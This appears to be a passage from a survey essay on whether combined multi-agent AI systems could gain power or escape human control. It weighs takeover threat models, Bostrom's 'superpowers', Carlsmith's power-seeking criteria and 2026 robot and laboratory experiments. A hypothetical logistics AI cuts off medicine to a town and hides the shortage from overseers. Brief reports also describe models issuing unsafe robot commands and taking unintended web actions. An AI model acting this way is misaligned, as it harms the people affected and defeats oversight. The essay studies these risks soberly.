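It could be hard to tell when a patchwork had become generally capable, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve many kinds of cognitive tasks that no member can solve alone. They also suggest tracking how difficult these tasks are, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a lot of information. A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group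 was also accumulating resources.

These signs are sensible but hard to measure. Anyone measuring them would need records from many companies and would have to test the agents both separately and together. Even counting the members of a group could be difficult, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted. The change might be gradual, or it might be sudden if somebody introduces a better way to distribute the work.

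### When better coordination is enough

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models such a sudden change mathematically. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses whether to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't tell who should go end up choosing at random and average 2.5.

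Each agent carries a record of the roles it has taken, which others can read with some error. An agent that has usually gone tends to go again, and others tend to defer to it, which strengthens its record. Whether this feedback produces lasting roles depends on a product of four factors, the loop gain:

loop gain = persistence of records × agents' skill at reading signals × quality of the channel between agents × strength of the convention.

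Chance differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until the agents have settled into different roles. The quality of the channel depends partly on how the platform pairs the agents. Pairing high-status agents with low-status ones doubles the gain compared with random pairing, so a group with a gain of 0.6 would rise to 1.2 and cross the transition. Testing each agent before and after would not detect this, because no agent would have changed.

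For a given quality of signals and memory, agents below a certain skill level never form lasting roles, however well the platform pairs them. Above that level, roles may appear one at a time or all at once. An operator could predict some of this by studying how the agents' records vary, but an outsider would need the operator's permission to do so, and Puelma Touzel sees little incentive for operators to help.

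Puelma Touzel suggests that the group above the transition is the coordinated collective that the patchwork hypothesis describes. This goes well beyond the results, since agents that have learned who goes first are still far from general intelligence. The results also come from equations and simulations rather than experiments with real AI agents. They explain how tests of individual agents could miss an important change in a group, but give no reason to think that such a change is close.

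### What connections cost

An error can pass from one part to the next at every connection. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures this by dividing the error rate of a group of agents by that of a single agent on the same task. The group adds errors if the result is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses agents that work on separate parts of a task, where the arithmetic is the same as for a chain of steps. If ten agents each make an error 5% of the time, the group fails 40% of the time, eight times as often as one agent. If a central agent checks the work and catches three-quarters of the errors, the group fails about 12% of the time. The paper cites measurements in which independent agents made 17.2 times as many errors as a single agent, and groups with a central coordinator made 4.4 times as many. These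 figures would differ for other tasks, but they suggest that checking greatly reduces errors while still leaving groups with more than a single agent makes.

Communication also takes time and computing. If every agent in a group of 10 talks to every other, there are 45 pairs, and in a group of 100 there are 4,950. With a central coordinator, each agent needs only one link, but the coordinator has to read all the messages. AI agents have some advantages over human organisations. Tomašev and colleagues point out that they can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of the same model, and could all report directly to one coordinator without layers of managers. But a single task can still involve many calls between agents. In the harness experiment, the best-trained model called copies of itself an average of 98 times per task.

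These drawbacks make small groups with a coordinator a better choice than large, loose networks, at least for work where a single mistake does serious damage. Companies may still use larger networks and accept some waste if the specialists are cheap enough.

### Does a network need one goal?

Someone or something also has to set the goal for the agents. People set it in the Virtual Lab, and in the financial example it came with the request to agent A. A large market of agents may have no overall goal, since each agent works for a different customer and some compete with each other.

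One answer is that such a market isn't a combined system, because the definition requires several abilities to serve one goal. Drexler gives reasons to take this seriously. There is no standard way to add up the goals of separate agents, and even rational agents may fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. A customer can also ask one agent to criticise another's proposal, which wouldn't be possible if they were a single agent. On this view, the market has no intentions, so it would be a mistake to fear them.

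The opposite answer is that the missing goal makes little difference. Premise 6 covers harm that results from what users want, so one user with a harmful goal would be enough if the network could carry it out. A market can also cause harm that nobody wants, as the share-price forecaster and the trading program did in the earlier example. A group can also acquire something like its own goals. Tomašev and colleagues compare some groups of agents to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of their members. Drexler accepts that people could assemble services into a single powerful agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it.

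Both answers can be right about the same network at different times. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents working for hundreds of customers. The market has no common goal, and any harm it causes as a whole is more like a financial crash than the result of a plan. Then one customer's agent hires 40 of the others for a project and passes work among them without asking anyone. If those 40 have several superhuman abilities between them, they are a combined system until the project ends.

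## Do people with separate machines already have the same powers?

A building firm also uses several superhuman abilities for one goal. Its site manager has a crane, a computer and a forecast of tomorrow's wind. Shipping companies and armies combine far more. If a combined AI system only does what such organisations already do, but faster, the claim that it creates a new kind of risk looks doubtful. Two pairs of computer scientists have developed this objection in detail.

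### A human chief executive with AI engineers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that one AI system may someday far outperform today's people in many fields. But they don't think this settles who would win a conflict, because people will have AI tools too. They think the right comparison is between people with these tools and an AI that pursues its own long-term plans, perhaps with the same tools. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm staffed entirely by AI, including its chief executive.

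Their argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares for next week. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until the company has tried it. Systems with short-term goals can still act in the world, and Barak and Edelman give self-driving cars and share-trading programs as examples.

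People would lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals existed and were so much more useful than AIs with short-term goals, in several important fields, that anyone without one fell far behind. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that such AIs will exist, but they doubt that their advantage would be so large.

Their main reason is that foresight has limits. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but its advantage shrinks over longer periods, and greater ability might not help much. For example, if small errors in a forecast double every month, a forecaster whose initial errors are a thousand times smaller can predict only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Barak and Edelman think large-scale human affairs are similarly unpredictable, so elaborate strategies of moves and countermoves would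 be much less useful than in chess.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. This evidence is weaker, because the average score among chief executives rose with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest, so the ability may help. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a machine far outside the human range.

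Barak and Edelman's argument also concerns training. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long task, small chances of a dead end at each step add up, so it rarely succeeds and learns little. They therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and saw no reason why this would reliably produce long-term goals. Their example is the language model GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of human text. A model that maximised its total score over a long passage could write "blah" endlessly, because the next "blah" is easy to predict after about ten repetitions, but GPT-3 doesn't do this.

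Barak and Edelman add that engineers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, and that checking an answer is easier than finding it. People could then benefit from a smarter system without trusting it. An AI chief executive would need far more trust, because its strategy might be like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by examining a vast number of possible moves. They doubt that a sensible board would follow such a strategy blindly.

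Progress since GPT-3 partly supports them. The clearest successes of 2026 are proofs and calculations, which experts or computers can check, while the best machines have only matched professionals in forecasting. The argument about training is weaker now. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to teach models long chains of reasoning. Barak, who has since joined OpenAI, wrote in *State of AI safety* in early 2026 that capabilities were still improving exponentially and that society was not ready for AI. Neither point contradicts the earlier essay, which predicted breakthroughs and took other AI risks seriously.

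A more basic problem is that long-term success may not require long-range prediction. An AI could pursue a ten-year goal by making small corrections every hour based on new information. Unpredictability hurts anyone who commits to an elaborate plan, but it protects people much less against a rival that notices changes sooner and adjusts more often. One reader also objected, in a comment on the essay, that an AI would need only one strategy that people couldn't match.

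### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its largest effects will take decades because products, habits and organisations change slowly. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

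Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and argue that power is what matters for AI's effects. For example, a system that can design a better factory still needs land, permits, suppliers and funding to build one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They compare AI's slow adoption to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost.

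Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human ability includes the tools people have mastered as well as their biology. On this view, better AI makes people more capable, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton could do more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was smarter.

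Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people in chess, where speed matters greatly. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses chess as an example of a task where computation limits human ability. He says that writing has intrinsic limits and that medical research is limited by what people know, and he concludes that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor think trained people's forecasts are already close to the best possible accuracy, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

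The prediction that AI won't outperform human forecasters has held so far, but by a smaller margin. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, cited a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that this had probably happened in July 2026, about a year early. Matching superforecasters doesn't refute the prediction, and if chance really limits how accurate forecasts can be, AI and humans may remain equally accurate.

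The reply also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is true by definition, because if the human side always includes the latest AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. Its example is "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. The former champion Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers, but the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

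A better test is how much the person adds when the AI is already present. In the notation used earlier for complementary abilities, this is V(person and AI) − V(AI). In chess it is now about zero. In open-ended research it is probably still large, because agents do poorly alone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers frontier agents produced in initial tests of such research. The value will differ between tasks and change as AI improves, so no definition of human ability can guarantee that people will keep contributing.

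Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, but their conclusion has changed less. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave self-improvement as a possible cause. The first question on the research agenda that Kapoor and colleagues published in November was how to measure progress towards self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

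Self-improvement looks less remote than it did in 2025. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, but stressed that its estimates were very uncertain. Anthropic, which had commissioned METR's report, removed the most useful evidence from it, supposedly because competitors might have learned from that evidence. Even if the estimates are right, faster AI research is a gain in capability, and Anthropic would still need permits and factories to turn its discoveries into power over the physical world.

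### What people do besides connecting machines

Both pairs of researchers mainly compare how much people and AI can achieve. But a person who adds nothing to the result may still be able to stop it.

People also limit how much an organisation can do, because they are slow, few and costly. Suppose a fraudster wants to send a personal letter to each of a million victims. An office of 100 people who spend ten minutes on each letter would write 4,800 in an eight-hour day and take about seven months to finish. An AI system could do it much faster, and the fraudster wouldn't have to recruit 100 accomplices. An article from the publisher O'Reilly largely agrees with the idea of AI as normal technology but raises concerns about this kind of risk, because AI can do things at volumes and speeds that were never possible before.

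In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and productive, and that reason weakens if taxes on AI profits replace that revenue. They expect competition to push decision-makers to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to lose out to those who don't.

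This is a serious challenge to Barak and Edelman's comparison of two firms, because the human-led firm's own board might replace its staff, and eventually its chief executive, with AI simply to save money, without the AI firm having to outwit the chief executive. The AI's advantage doesn't have to be overwhelming either. If one firm grows three per cent faster than another each year, its size relative to the other doubles in about 24 years. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, however, that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and considers the case for expecting this speculative.

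The answer depends largely on whether people keep supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to become a growing share of human work. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has not heard a reason why AI couldn't manage other AIs too. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually only reading results and reports. People in that position could still refuse to continue, but they might not know enough to see why they should.

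People are not always good safeguards, because they get tired, take bribes and carry out orders they think are wrong. AI could do some of the checking instead. Barak and Edelman, for example, suggest using short-term AI to monitor other AI systems. But an automated check is a safe replacement for a human one only if it works, and whoever controls it could switch it off.

### Where the planning happens

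In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed the danger of AI systems that seek power. He focused on systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at tasks that can bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, business strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

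Carlsmith holds that advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness matter together because each supplies something power-seeking needs. A system without advanced capability might try to gain power but would be much easier to stop. A system that couldn't plan couldn't act on what it knew about power, and a planner without strategic awareness wouldn't recognise power as a useful step. A system with all three could work out that money, computing power or avoiding shutdown would help with almost any objective. If its objectives conflicted with what people wanted, it might pursue these advantages at people's expense.

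A firm with separate tools also has all three properties, so the objection is hard to dismiss. Its machines supply much of the capability, while its staff do the planning and understand what power is good for. But the firm's plans depend on people who have their own interests and legal duties, and who may disagree with one another. A combined system could plan and act without involving any such people.

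### One logistics network run in two ways

Suppose a company delivers food and medicine from 40 warehouses with 600 lorries. At first, its staff use separate programs to forecast demand, order stock and plan routes, and they carry the results from one program to the next. The company then gives all this work to one AI system. Drivers and warehouse workers remain, but each sees only the next few instructions.

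If "qualitatively new" means that the system can do something its parts could not, the objection mostly succeeds. No single program could deliver medicine to a town, but the staff and their programs already do it every day. Speed could still matter in an emergency. If a flood closes the main roads and each lorry's route takes a dispatcher two minutes to replan, 20 dispatchers would need an hour to replan the routes of all 600 lorries, while the AI system might need a minute. This could save a delivery if the water is rising quickly, but on most days an hour's delay would matter little.

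The objection also applies to the claim that the system could fail in a new way, with every part doing its job but the whole network going wrong. Logistics managers already know this problem as the bullwhip effect. When sales rise, each business in the supply chain orders a little extra in case sales keep rising. If shops sell 10% more and each of four businesses in turn makes the increase a fifth larger, the factory's orders rise by about 21%. The AI system might make these familiar swings worse by reacting every minute, or reduce them by using the shops' sales figures at every stage.

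Even if people with separate machines already have the same powers, combining those powers in one AI system can stop an existing safeguard from working. Suppose the owner wants to cut off medicine to a town because its mayor has offended him. With separate programs, perhaps 50 planners, buyers and dispatchers would have to help or would notice. If each has an independent 2% chance of blocking the plan or telling a newspaper, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the AI system leaves only three people who could notice, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another and a company can replace someone who refuses. But with fewer people able to stop him, the owner is more dangerous even if the company's forecasts, routes and lorries are no better than before.

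The system itself, rather than its owner, might make the harmful decision. A system with Carlsmith's three properties and a badly chosen objective could cut off the town because serving it was unprofitable, then hide the shortage so that nobody changed the objective. A human-run company could do the same, but some of its staff would have to know about the deception, and a court could punish them for it.

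Even this reading doesn't meet the strict definition of a new kind of risk, because the safeguard can disappear gradually. If separate programs had replaced half of the 50 staff, the chance that someone would object or leak would have fallen from 64% to 40% before the company combined their abilities in one system. Each of those programs would therefore have posed some of the same risk.

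## How much control over its surroundings would a combined system have?

The AI system that ran the logistics company could cut off a town only because it already had 600 lorries to direct. Without them, it could have drawn up the same plan but not carried it out. How much a combined system could control therefore depends on the resources it can direct as well as how clever it is.

### Four needs

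To control something, a system has to observe it, predict what it will do next, act on it, and correct the action when the result is wrong. A dam operator, for example, reads the water level, estimates how much rain is coming, opens the gates, and adjusts them as the level changes.

Suppose a storm sends 500 cubic metres of water a second into the reservoir for 15 hours, and the gates can release at most 300. The reservoir would gain 10.8 million cubic metres but has room for only 7.2 million, so it would overflow after ten hours, however skilfully the operator handled the gates. With five hours' warning, she could prevent this. If the ordinary inflow is 100 cubic metres a second, opening the gates fully before the storm would remove a net 200 a second, which would free the extra 3.6 million cubic metres needed in five hours.

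In this case, prediction makes up for weak gates. It can't make up for jammed ones, because the operator can't prevent a flood without moving the gates, even if she knows exactly when it will come. A stuck gauge is as bad, since she won't know how much room is left. Storm forecasts are also never exactly right, so she has to keep checking the water level and adjusting the gates. A system that is superhuman at one of the four needs may therefore gain little control if it lacks another.

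### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, divide the same work into predicting the world and steering it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, they define an intelligence as anything that does both, whatever it is made of. The stock market does some of the predicting, because today's share price is a good guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish does some of the steering, because it pushes the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries.

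Anyone can check a prediction against what happens, so two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree. But two systems equally good at steering toward outcomes may pursue different ones, just as equally able generals may fight on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which describes how it trades one outcome against another. Evidence can correct the probabilities but not the utility function, so more computing and data may fix a system's mistaken forecasts without bringing its goals any closer to what people want.

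They also doubt that anyone could build a superhuman predictor that doesn't steer. Predicting the physical world sometimes takes experiments, and whoever runs one may have to change the plan partway through, for example on finding that it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing which line of thought to follow is a kind of steering.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, objects that this definition merges understanding with acting. If intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, and the book assumes what it needs to prove. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but not clear it. According to the review, steering also requires feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals. The point about experiments shows only that a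 system unable to act can't make certain predictions. For example, a weather model that could run experiments would forecast better, but it still couldn't control the weather.

The reviewer is right that a definition can't show that prediction and steering occur together. Changing the magnets in a laboratory is also a much smaller feat than steering a society. The review is weaker on the technology. It describes language models as prediction without steering, and says that the parts of an agent that set goals and plan use traditional, interpretable methods. But developers now train models by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks, and in several robot experiments from 2026 the model itself chose each movement. Researchers can measure how much steering comes with prediction.

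### How far ahead anyone can see

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic process, in which small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*)

days, where *e* is the error in the first measurements and *E* is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring ten times better then adds 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 days. To see a whole year further, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better.

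A cleverer forecaster can't escape this limit, because the formula already assumes a perfect model and unlimited computing. Real forecasters have neither, so more intelligence can still improve their predictions. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists three limits on long-term prediction: uncertain data, an uncertain model and limited computing time. Better software could ease the second and third. Averages are also easier to predict than details. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Vienna on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

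People may be far from the limits of prediction in some fields. Sotala points out that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. A field can also become more predictable, as weather did when meteorologists replaced guesswork with theory. Still, the best AI forecasters had only matched skilled people by summer 2026, so a large superhuman lead remains speculative.

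Sotala concludes that no system could make a single plan covering every possibility, but that a system might still react and adapt faster than its human opponents. Similarly, a chess expert beats a novice without being able to work out a winning strategy from the first move.

A system that corrects a process often enough can hold it near a target for years using only short forecasts. Suppose the process's distance from its target doubles every two days, and each correction brings it back to within one unit, the smallest distance the system can measure. With daily corrections, which require only a one-day forecast, the distance never exceeds about 1.4 units. With weekly corrections it can reach about 11 units, and with corrections every 30 days, about 33,000.

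Daily correction works only if the system can act strongly enough to reverse a day's drift and can see the result in time. Nobody can act on the weather that strongly. In markets and politics, other people also respond to each move, and the reviewer in Reason expects their reactions to constrain even a superintelligent system. Correction also can't help after an irreversible mistake, such as when the dam operator's gate setting has already caused a flood.

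### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that power grows in proportion to intelligence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built. On this view, we shouldn't expect one mind somewhat cleverer than a person to match the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

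Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But a person's power also depends on their job, money and legal rights, and people may choose not to give AI systems any of these. If a system's owners keep its earnings, it can't use them to gain influence. Among people, at least, intelligence seems to be a modest advantage. Grace cites an estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

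The comparison with one genius is less reassuring for software that its owner can copy. A hundred thousand copies working together would be more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. Grace accepts this in principle, but considers it an open empirical question how much new mental labour there would be and how much of it would serve the systems' own goals. The room for improvement also varies between tasks. No machine can do better than draw against a careful player at noughts and crosses, but thinking faster helps a lot with tasks limited by thinking time.

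In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can reliably train an AI to share human values, but disagrees with them about how much power it would have over the physical world. They guess that a superintelligence might "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week and then design living things to serve as its factories. Lee replies that organisms are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, so somebody has to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

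Lee also thinks chess is a misleading model for such contests. Both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI system that sought power would start far behind governments and large companies. The physicist Enrico Fermi and the mathematician Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, because their ideas were useful only to a state that could enrich uranium or intercept messages.

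Even in chess, superhuman skill has limits. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a program DeepMind revealed in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day without studying human games, then beat Stockfish, the leading program. It still lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and many of the openings it found were ones people had played for centuries.

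It would also lose to people if it started far enough behind. The essay gives AlphaZero a rating of about 3,500 and a grandmaster 2,500, and estimates that playing without a queen would cost AlphaZero about 2,000 points. The grandmaster would then be 1,000 points ahead, and under the usual rating formula would expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−1000/400)) ≈ 99.7%.

This is a rough estimate, because AlphaZero didn't train for such games and a program that did might cope much better. A commenter on the essay also suspected that chess is a misleading example. Skill matters little in noughts and crosses, more in chess, and perhaps even more in Go, which allows a wider range of strategies. The real world allows more than any of these games, so a superhuman system might find more ways around a disadvantage there. That is a fair reason for caution, but a system with no money, machines or allies has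 a far greater disadvantage than a chess player without a queen.

### What AI systems can act through

Control over software is the easiest kind to give an AI system. Agents can operate ordinary software by looking at a screen, clicking and typing, so one with the right passwords can do much of what a person can do from a desk, including sending messages, changing a website and running code. It can spend money if somebody gives it a way to pay. It can also ask or pay people to act for it almost anywhere. Self-driving vehicles mostly depend on specialised systems such as Waymo's.

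Robots and laboratory equipment are the newest means for general-purpose models to act on the physical world, and several teams tested them in 2026. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford let ordinary coding agents control a robot arm through a picture of the scene with a virtual gripper drawn on it. The agent moves the virtual gripper, checks the new picture and adjusts the gripper as often as necessary before the real one moves to the same position. The team gave the models no extra training on robots.

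In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting three objects in a safe. Each model could take at most 40 actions per attempt and earned partial credit, such as 25% for getting the first object into the safe.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to connect to a robot dog's sensors, write programs to steer it, and make it fetch a beach ball. Human teams had attempted similar tasks in 2025.

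In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) at the University of Notre Dame had Claude Opus 5.5 run a chemistry bench through a robot arm. The model poured, heated and weighed liquids, took electrical measurements, and then combined these skills to make a gel that conducts electricity.

| Experiment | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated arm | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of trials; two weaker OpenAI models in 73% and 38% | The visual interface and a short guide to using it |
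| Hu and colleagues, real mobile robot | Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 trials | A similar interface and guide |
| Leet and colleagues | Best model's average score was 48.4%; finishing a whole task was fairly rare | Software to turn target positions into joint angles, and limits on each movement |
| Ilie and colleagues | Four set-up tasks in under 10 minutes, against 181 for the faster human team; failed to fetch the ball | A cable connection, the first prompt, and approval of commands and of each new task |
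| Xu and colleagues | Two gels with conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 S/m, against 0.71 for one made by hand | Refills, vessel changes, cable changes and checks of the bench, on request |

The first two teams' results differ partly because the teams set different limits on each attempt. Hu and colleagues allowed most simulated attempts up to an hour, while Leet and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 actions and think that allowing more would almost certainly have raised completion rates. The teams also used different tasks and robots.

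Both sets of results depend heavily on the models correcting their mistakes. Leet and colleagues found that models usually knew what to do next and how to recover from a failed action. For example, the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it held the thin wall of a bowl or nothing, so the stronger models tested their grip by trying to lift the bowl. When a strong model scored badly, it had usually made a mistake it couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or shutting the safe too early. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) also lists recovery from small failures among the main strengths of frontier agents that control robots.

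A system that corrects its actions slowly still can't do fast tasks. Hu and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for catching a ball. Claude could position the robot dog behind the beach ball but couldn't guide the ball back. People could do this with a hand-held controller after some practice.

Harder tasks also expose other weaknesses. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models failed all 25 simulated tasks in the main test. The best of them completed 32% of an easier set, and success rates were lower for robots with more ways to move. Leet and colleagues describe another team that halted its tests of Astra on real robot arms after 33 recorded trials because the model kept issuing unsafe movement commands that damaged the hardware.

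Between July and October 2026, the best score in the tests by Leet and colleagues doubled about every 54 days. Four months is a short record, and that pace can't last on this test because one more doubling would take the best model almost to full marks. But the clumsiness of these models will probably become a weaker safeguard.

Laboratories are a good setting for such systems because they already have instruments that measure results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says they provide some of the clearest demonstrations of language models affecting the physical world. In one project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the model designed and refined 36,000 experiments over six months, about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous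 lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the project cut the cost of making a protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method and raised the yield by 27%.

This result is a partial answer to Lee. A machine can run many experiments at once, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* estimates that automated laboratories can complete thousands of reactions while a human team completes dozens. But six months of work produced a cheaper way to make a known protein, which is a much smaller achievement than creating new forms of life in a week. Better models than GPT-5 now exist and might need fewer experiments, but they would still have to wait for each reaction to finish.

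Observation and correction can improve prediction. At the chemistry bench at Notre Dame, Claude recorded what it believed had happened after each step and then checked an instrument. It found that liquid kept arriving after it had stopped pouring, so it stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early and later changed this to 1.2 grams. In another run, the camera showed that a lid Claude thought it was holding was on the bench. Such checks matter because a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which experts judged that only 24.9% of 607 protocols sent to an automated chemistry laboratory could be executed.

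### Can one ability bring the others?

People provided the machines in all of these experiments. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently able system might acquire what it lacked without their help. He lists six "superpowers", which are kinds of task at which a system might greatly excel. The first two columns of the table below summarise his list, and the third adds what a system would need besides skill.

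| Superpower | What it could bring | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Greater ability at other mental tasks | Computing power and time |
| Strategizing | Distant goals, despite opposition | Someone or something to carry out the plan |
| Social manipulation | People's help and permission | A way to reach people, and their trust |
| Hacking | Computers, data and money | A connection and a security flaw |
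| Technology research | New machines and weapons | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Money to buy influence and services | Customers, and control of its earnings |

Bostrom claims that a system with the first superpower could use it to acquire any of the others it lacked. A system that excelled at strategy might also acquire them, for example by arranging for human researchers to improve it. He leaves open whether a machine, such as a specialised engineering AI, could stay strong in only one of these areas for long.

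The 2026 experiments give some support to the claim about skills. Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics, and Ilie and colleagues attribute its progress to more general improvements. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 20% of the time when it had to command a robot's joints directly, so its much better performance with higher-level commands probably doesn't come from learned robot movements. The chemistry bench is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, because an agent used its programming skill to get better at laboratory work, with no change to the model's weights. The time it needed for each repeated task fell by 22% to 59% between the first and last runs.

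But a model may be good at many things because its training was broad, so its range of abilities isn't evidence that it used one to gain another. None of these systems redesigned itself. They show that skill can spread from programming to nearby tasks, but they don't show that one superpower leads to all six.

Access is harder to gain by skill alone. Claude could learn to pour accurately because somebody had put a robot arm, a balance and a beaker in front of it. Hacking and manipulation are the important exceptions, because success at either gives a system access that nobody meant to grant. Claude models have already taken unintended actions on real websites. Earning money is a slower route, and it fails if the owners keep the money, as Grace expects. A system that tried to use one superpower to gain the rest would have to get past the people who own the computers, bank accounts and factories.

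People may willingly give an AI system control of physical equipment. A researcher gave Claude control of a robot dog by plugging in a laptop and typing a prompt, and companies have commercial reasons to make similar connections. A system's access can change in an afternoon, much faster than its abilities, which usually take months of training to change. A test of what a system can do with its current actuators may therefore be out of date as soon as somebody adds another one.

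Feedback also differs between fields. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well, including weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters, and those whose experts perform badly, including parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. People in the first group tend to face similar tasks repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. An AI system would probably benefit from the same conditions.

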